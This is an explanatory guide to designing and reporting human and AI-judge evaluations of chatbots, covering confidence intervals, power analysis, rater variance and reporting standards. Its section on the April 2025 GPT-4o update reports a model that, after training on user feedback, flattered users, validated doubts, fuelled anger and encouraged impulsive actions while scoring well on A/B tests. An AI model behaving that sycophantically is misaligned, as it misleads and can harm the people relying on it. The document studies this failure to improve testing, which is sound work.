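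Each rater should see both chatbots' answers to a question, in random order and without the chatbots' names. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) measured how much it matters that the same person judges both, using nearly 140,000 ratings that professional translators gave to machine translations. Three translators had rated each translation, so the researchers could draw subsets of the ratings to imitate many smaller studies. They then calculated how often every statistically significant difference in one study would go the same way in a second.

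English–German rankings were about twice as stable when one rater judged all the systems' translations of a document as when the researchers assigned translations to raters without this rule. Without the rule, a lenient rater may happen to get more of one system's work. Riley and colleagues also recommend giving all raters an equal share of the translations so that nobody's taste dominates. Equal shares made the German rankings more stable but the Chinese ones less stable.

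The agency should report helpfulness, correctness and safety separately. Suppose raters pass or fail both chatbots' answers to 400 questions on each quality:

| Quality | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 70% | 75% |
| Correct | 92% | 88% |
| Safe | 98% | 97% |
| Average | 87% | 87% |

The average has not changed, but the share of wrong answers has risen from 8% to 12%. An agency that published only the average would miss the increase. The agency should decide before the test how large a loss of correctness or safety it would accept, because people are tempted to excuse a loss once they have seen a gain elsewhere.

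### How much of the result could be luck

Suppose the raters also choose the better answer to each of the 400 questions, and the new chatbot wins 220 times. Its win rate (p) is 55%. With n independent comparisons, the standard error, which measures how much the win rate would typically vary between tests of this size, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) = 0.0249

The 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × 0.0249, or about 50.1% to 59.9%. If the agency repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true win rate. The new chatbot is therefore probably better, but the margin could be tiny. With one fewer win, the interval would have started at 49.9%.

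A test with 400 comparisons can also easily miss a real improvement. If the true win rate is 55%, the confidence interval has only about an even chance of lying wholly above 50%. To raise that chance to 80%, the agency needs about 780 comparisons, or about 4,900 if the true win rate is 52%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide from Anthropic, recommends this kind of calculation, known as power analysis, to check whether a planned test can detect the difference that matters.

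The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. They would not be if the agency had collected its 400 comparisons by having four people judge each of 100 questions, because people judging the same pair of answers tend to agree. If the correlation between two verdicts on the same question were 0.3, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.3), or 1.38, and the interval would become 48.3% to 61.7%, which includes 50%. Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if every question were independent.

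When both chatbots answer the same questions, the agency should calculate the interval from the difference on each question. In the example, 280 of the old chatbot's answers were helpful and 300 of the new one's. If the agency treats these as separate samples, the improvement is 5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 11.2. But if only the new answer was helpful on 50 questions and only the old one on 30, working from the pairs narrows the interval to 0.6 to 9.4. Pairing removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others for both chatbots.

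The same calculation applies to losses. Suppose the old chatbot alone was correct on 28 questions and the new one alone on 12. The change in correctness is −4 points, with an interval from −7.1 to −0.9. If the agency had tested 100 questions and found the same proportions, the interval would have run from −10 to 2, and someone could truthfully have reported "no significant loss of correctness". The agency should therefore check whether it could accept a loss as large as the worst end of the interval.

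Rare failures require a different formula for the confidence interval, because the usual one gives an interval of zero width when the test finds no failures. If the new chatbot passes all 100 adversarial conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, the highest rate at which it would have at least a 5% chance of passing them all.

A lucky result is also more likely when developers test several versions and keep the best. If five new versions are all exactly as good as the old one, and the agency tests each on different questions, there is a 12% chance that at least one will appear significantly better. The agency should test the version that scored best again on new questions.

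A chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time. The agency could collect several answers to each question and average their scores, but adding new questions usually helps more. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to easy, collecting two answers to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and even unlimited answers cut it by only two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions cuts it by half. Miller advises against making the model less random just for the test, since this changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

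### More questions or more raters

Ratings cost money, so the agency has to decide whether to have many questions rated once or fewer questions rated several times. Suppose its raters score how much better the new answer is, from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). The average score varies between tests for three reasons:

- The new chatbot improves more on some questions than on others (item variance).
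- Some raters like the new chatbot more than others do, whatever the question (rater variance).
- Raters make slips and react differently to particular answers (residual variance).

With N questions and K ratings of each, shared equally among the raters,

variance of the average = item variance / N + residual variance / (N × K) + rater variance / number of raters

Suppose the item variance is 0.40, the residual variance 0.60 and the rater variance 0.05, and the agency can pay for 1,000 ratings by ten people. Each person gives 100 ratings under either plan:

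| | 1,000 questions rated once | 100 questions rated ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Item variance | 0.40 / 1,000 = 0.0004 | 0.40 / 100 = 0.0040 |
| Residual variance | 0.60 / 1,000 = 0.0006 | 0.60 / 1,000 = 0.0006 |
| Rater variance | 0.05 / 10 = 0.0050 | 0.05 / 10 = 0.0050 |
| Total | 0.0060 | 0.0096 |
| Standard error | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| 95% interval if the average score is 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.33 | −0.01 to 0.37 |

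Rating 1,000 questions once is better, because only the item variance differs between the plans. This holds for any values of the three variances, as long as the agency wants an average and new questions cost nothing.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only ten raters. If the agency doubled its budget and had the same ten people rate 2,000 questions, the standard error would fall only from 0.077 to 0.074. If it kept to 1,000 ratings but split them among 20 people, the standard error would fall to 0.059.

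New questions are not always free. A caseworker might have to invent a realistic family and work out what it is entitled to. If preparing a question costs c times as much as one rating, the best number of ratings per question is

K = √(c × residual variance / item variance)

If c is 9, this gives √(9 × 0.60 / 0.40) = 3.7, or about four ratings per question.

The agency can estimate the variances in a pilot in which several raters judge the same questions. This approach, called generalizability theory, comes from research on human raters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends it to AI judges. On a set of safety questions, the choice of AI judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 17%. The wording of the judges' instructions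 accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, the questions accounted for 80% of the variance. Adding judges would therefore help most on the safety questions, while adding questions would help most on MMLU.

Ignoring differences between judges also makes a large test look more precise than it is. In two of Messing's examples, the usual standard error was 53–70% smaller than the corrected one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about comparing AI systems. If some judges favour a particular system, the resulting error shrinks only with more judges, not more questions.

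### How many raters each item needs

Published advice on how many ratings each item needs seems to conflict. Riley and colleagues compared rating each translation once with rating half as many documents twice. Rating more documents once gave more stable rankings for both languages, so they recommend a single rating per item. But Korn and Welty (2026), in the Google Research article *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that three to five raters per item are often too few and that developers often need more than ten.

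In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, built a simulator and fitted it to five sets of real human labels, including ratings of toxic comments and the DICES safety ratings. They used it to produce labels from two models, one whose labels varied in the same way as people's and one whose labels contained some random noise. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings a statistical test needed to show that the first model was better.

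The revised model was tested with several measures. One compared the model's most common label for each item with the one people gave most often. Another, total variation, added up the differences between how often the model and people chose each label. If 60% of people call a comment toxic but the model does so 80% of the time, the difference is 0.2 for "toxic" and 0.2 for "not toxic", a total of 0.4.

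| Ratings | Majority label: total ratings needed (per item) | Spread of opinion: total ratings needed (per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive comments (D3code) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |

The Google and Rochester researchers also found that one or two ratings per item were best for majority labels on these three datasets. Their advice to use more than ten applies mainly to measuring the spread of opinion. Riley and colleagues instead measured the average score of each translation system.

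The difference arises because, when scores are averaged, one rater's overly high score for one answer can cancel out another's overly low score for a different answer. A distance from public opinion can't be negative, so errors in it add up. Suppose 70% of citizens would accept an answer. If the agency asks one person, its estimate will be 0% or 100%, which is wrong by 42 points on average. With ten people the average error is 11 points, and with 100 it is about 4. Asking one person about each of a thousand other answers would not reduce the 42-point error.

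Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found the same pattern with numerical ratings. Adding raters per item helped when the researchers measured how far each model's scores were from people's, while adding items helped when they only counted which model was closer on each item. A win rate also records one winner per question, which is another reason for the agency to spend its money on more questions.

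There are reasons for some caution about the very high numbers of raters in the simulations. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers only about eight comments, and eight questions are too few for an agency to judge its chatbot. The number per item also counted the model's own responses, so some of the benefit may have come from sampling the model more often. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number per item for the spread of opinion on these three datasets was only five to seven. They have not checked the simulations by collecting new ratings.

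The rule for majority labels doesn't always hold either. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings instead of simulating them. One rating per item was still best for majority labels on the toxic comments, but the best number was 40 for DICES and 100 for D3code. Accounting for the same people rating many items raised the number of ratings needed on the toxic comments from 500 to 2,500, so a budget that treats every rating as independent is likely to be too small.

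Riley and colleagues' advice has limits too. Their raters were experienced professionals, and the study compared only one rating per translation with two. The paper cites earlier research with crowdworkers in which each translation needed at least 15 ratings for a dependable score. But that research was about scoring individual translations accurately, which is harder than ranking systems.

| What the agency wants to know | How to spend the ratings |
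|---|---|
| Whether the new chatbot is better on average | As many questions as possible, rated once, by many different raters |
| How often most people would pass its answers | Usually more questions, but check with a pilot |
| How divided people are about its answers | More than ten raters for each answer, on enough questions to be representative |
| Whether one particular answer is acceptable | Several raters for that answer |

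For an ordinary release, the agency could collect one rating for each of 800 questions and a second rating, from a different rater, for 200 of them. It needs the second ratings to calculate agreement between its raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

None of these calculations helps if the test measures the wrong thing. OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days of releasing it and published two articles explaining what had happened.

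The update combined several changes intended, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory of earlier conversations also increased sycophancy in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

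OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results before the release. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time.

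OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable figures against the unease of a few testers. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

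The first article, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In it, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between personalities. It did not mention the testers' concerns until the second article, on 2 May, in which it promised to:

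- treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to experts who try the model by hand
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and improve its other automated and A/B tests
- let volunteers try some models before release
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented the release. OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the update had trained the model to score well on that feedback. Testing with more users would only have given a more precise estimate of the same misleading result. OpenAI published no figures from the tests and did not separate the effects of the changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the new reward signal contributed.

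The benefits agency needs at least one measure that wasn't used in training, such as how many citizens who used the new chatbot sent in a complete application before the deadline. It should also decide in advance who can stop a release when caseworkers object. If a caseworker says the new answers feel too reassuring, the agency can test this by writing 50 questions that people who don't qualify might ask, and counting how often each chatbot makes it clear that they don't qualify.

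### What a report must state

Readers can judge a test only if they know how it was run, but researchers often leave out these details. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, June 2026) audited 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long AI-written text. The auditors looked for 20 details and counted one as reported if the paper said anything about it. The median paper reported seven, and none reported all 20.

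The table gives the share of papers that reported some of these details, and what the benefits agency might write:

| Detail | Papers that reported it | What the agency might write |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | 98% | "Which answer is better, and whether each is helpful, correct and safe" |
| Number of items | 85% | "800 questions that citizens asked in October" |
| Number of raters | 77% | "20 caseworkers, none of whom had supplied training data" |
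| Guidelines | 52% | The full text, in an appendix |
| Agreement between raters | 46% | "Two raters chose the same answer on 74% of the 200 questions that both judged" |
| Where the raters came from | 35% | "Volunteers from four regional offices" |
| Steps to ensure quality | 22% | "A practice session and ten hidden checks for each rater" |
| Standard error or confidence interval | 10% | "The new chatbot won 55% of comparisons (95% interval 51% to 59%, allowing for differences between raters)" |
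| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% | "800 comparisons give about an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%" |

The missing confidence intervals and power analyses matter because many of the tests were small. Papers that reported the number of items used a median of 170. If a study used 170 independent comparisons to choose between two models, a win rate of 57% would have a 95% confidence interval from just under 50% to 64%, so the researchers could not rule out that the models were equally good. The most common number of raters was three, which is too few to show how much the result depends on which raters were chosen.

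Mei and colleagues accept that not all 20 details apply to every study, but they expect most studies to report 15 or 16. Only five papers reported more than 13. To show that reporting these details needn't take much space, they describe their own audit in a single paragraph that others can use as a template. That paragraph puts the auditors' agreement on yes-or-no questions at 73%, but the paper's methods section puts it at 81%. Before the agency publishes its report, someone who didn't write it should recalculate every figure from the raters' original verdicts.
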